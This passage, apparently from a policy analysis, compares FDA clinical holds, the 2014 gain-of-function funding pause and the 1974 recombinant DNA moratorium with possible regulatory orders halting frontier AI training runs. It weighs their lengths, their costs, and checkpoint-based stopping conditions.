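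The pause lasted 38 months. The government had allowed six months for its advisers to make recommendations and three more for officials to write a policy, but each stage took about 19 months. The advisers commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits and delivered their recommendations in May 2016. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and HHS took another eleven months to adopt its own rules. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause for its researchers on December 19, 2017. The pause continued for other departments because none of them adopted the required review process.

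A team that did nothing for 38 months would keep only about a fifth of its know-how at the rate of forgetting Benkard measured at Lockheed. These laboratories kept working on related problems, so they presumably lost much less. But most of the 38 months went into writing rules, and scientists whose projects were on hold could do nothing to speed up the writing.

### The rules that followed and the 2025 pause

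Under the 2017 rules, a department-level panel reviewed any proposal likely to create a highly transmissible and highly virulent human pathogen by enhancing an existing one. The panel considered eight criteria, including whether the potential benefits justified the risks, whether a safer experiment could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could work safely and respond to accidents.

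Epstein found that HHS reviewed only four proposals in seven years. Two were for paused studies, and HHS approved them after changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits. Counting the ten exemptions, at least 12 of the 21 paused studies went ahead in some form. HHS funded only the less dangerous part of the third proposal and rejected the fourth.

The figure of four seems too low, because in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Epstein concludes that either the respondents misunderstood the definition or the rules were missing most of the research. Developers might be equally unsure whether a model met a regulator's definition, and they would have a stronger financial reason to decide that it did not.

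The government published a broader policy in May 2024, due to take effect a year later. On May 5, 2025, just before that date, President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to replace the policy. His order could interrupt many more kinds of work than the 2014 pause because it covered any infectious agent or toxin, not just three groups of viruses. It also repeated the pause's main weakness, which was that work would resume only after the government had finished writing a policy.

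### The recombinant DNA moratorium

A much shorter halt took place in 1974, soon after biologists learned to join DNA from different species. That July, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that could multiply inside bacteria.

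In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments would remain off limits. NIH turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

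| | Clinical hold | Gain-of-function pause, 2014 | Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Giving a drug to people in the trials concerned | New federal funding for experiments that could make three groups of viruses more dangerous | Two kinds of DNA experiment |
| Reasons | A letter to each company within 30 days | A public announcement for the whole field | A public letter to scientists |
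| What could go on | Laboratory work and, under a partial hold, other trials | Monitoring, computer models, exempted projects | Other DNA research |
| How work resumed | The company fixed the listed problems | The government adopted a new policy | Scientists agreed on precautions |
| Length | 6.2 months on average, for the gene-therapy holds that ended | 38 months | About 7 months |

All three halts were narrow enough to let most of the field carry on. They differed most in who could end them. A drug company on hold knows what it has to fix and can start at once. A virologist in 2015 could seek an exemption, but otherwise had to wait for several committees and two administrations. The 2014 announcement gave good public reasons for the pause, but a laboratory could not learn from them how to get its project restarted.

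The June directive to Anthropic came as quickly as a hold on a drug trial, but without the explanation that accompanies one. An order against Larch 2 would waste less if it came with a letter like the FDA's that identified the training runs covered, the fault, and the evidence needed to lift the order.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI advances much faster than either field. Virus samples keep in a freezer, and most questions about bird flu are still worth asking three years later, but a half-trained model loses its value sooner. On Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the Larch 2 checkpoint would be worth finishing for only about 7.4 months. A hold of 6.2 months would leave it barely worth using, and one of 8.4 months would make it obsolete. After 38 months, Tarn would need less than 1% of the original computing power to train an equally good model.

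The FDA's deadlines would also be too long for AI. The agency has 30 days to explain a hold, while OpenAI's whole September pause lasted 11. An AI regulator would probably have to give its reasons within days and review a developer's answer within a week or two, which would require expert staff who already knew the model. The FDA had trouble recruiting enough reviewers because industry paid more, and Peter Marks, then the head of its biologics centre, blamed part of the rise in gene-therapy holds on the shortage, according to Kweder and Hilscher. An AI regulator would surely face a wider salary gap.

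Rivals are less of a problem for a drug company whose trial is on hold than for an AI developer ordered to stop work. The drug company's patents usually prevent others from selling the same drug while it waits, and any competitor that wants to test a drug on Americans has to satisfy the same regulator. Tarn has no patent on most of what makes Larch 2 valuable, and Fell may find the same methods within months. A rival abroad may not have to satisfy any comparable regulator.

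The gain-of-function pause bound only people who wanted federal money. Lipsitch argued for extending it to privately funded experiments, but that would have required new regulations or legislation. Private investors pay for most frontier AI development, so a similar halt on federal funding would hardly affect Tarn. The 1974 moratorium is a slightly more hopeful precedent, because a voluntary request was enough when only a few laboratories could do the work. Only a few companies can train frontier models today, but they have far more money at stake than Berg's colleagues did.

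The FDA also knows much better than AI evaluators do what to test. It can tell a company which impurity to measure or which animal study to repeat, because toxicologists have agreed on methods over decades. The process works less smoothly where the science is newer, as the higher rate of holds on gene therapies suggests. AI evaluators have even fewer agreed methods, as the June dispute over Fable 5's safeguards showed.

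Virus researchers had a similar problem deciding which experiments to stop. Some objected that nobody could "reasonably anticipate" the properties of a virus before making it, just as Tarn cannot be sure how good Larch 2 will be at hacking before training it. Epstein replies that it makes no sense to complete a project in order to find out whether it should have gone ahead. He is right about viruses, which become dangerous as soon as someone makes them. A regulator has more chances to intervene in a training run, because evaluators can test checkpoints along the way and stop the run if a dangerous ability appears.

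NIH once used a condition of this kind. During the pause, it funded work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology on viruses that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. NIH decided that the pause did not cover the project, but the grant required the researchers to stop and report back if an altered virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. The same approach could let Tarn keep training Larch 2 until its score on an agreed hacking test passed a set limit. Someone other than Tarn would need to run the test, because the Wuhan condition relied on the researchers to report a result that would stop their own work.
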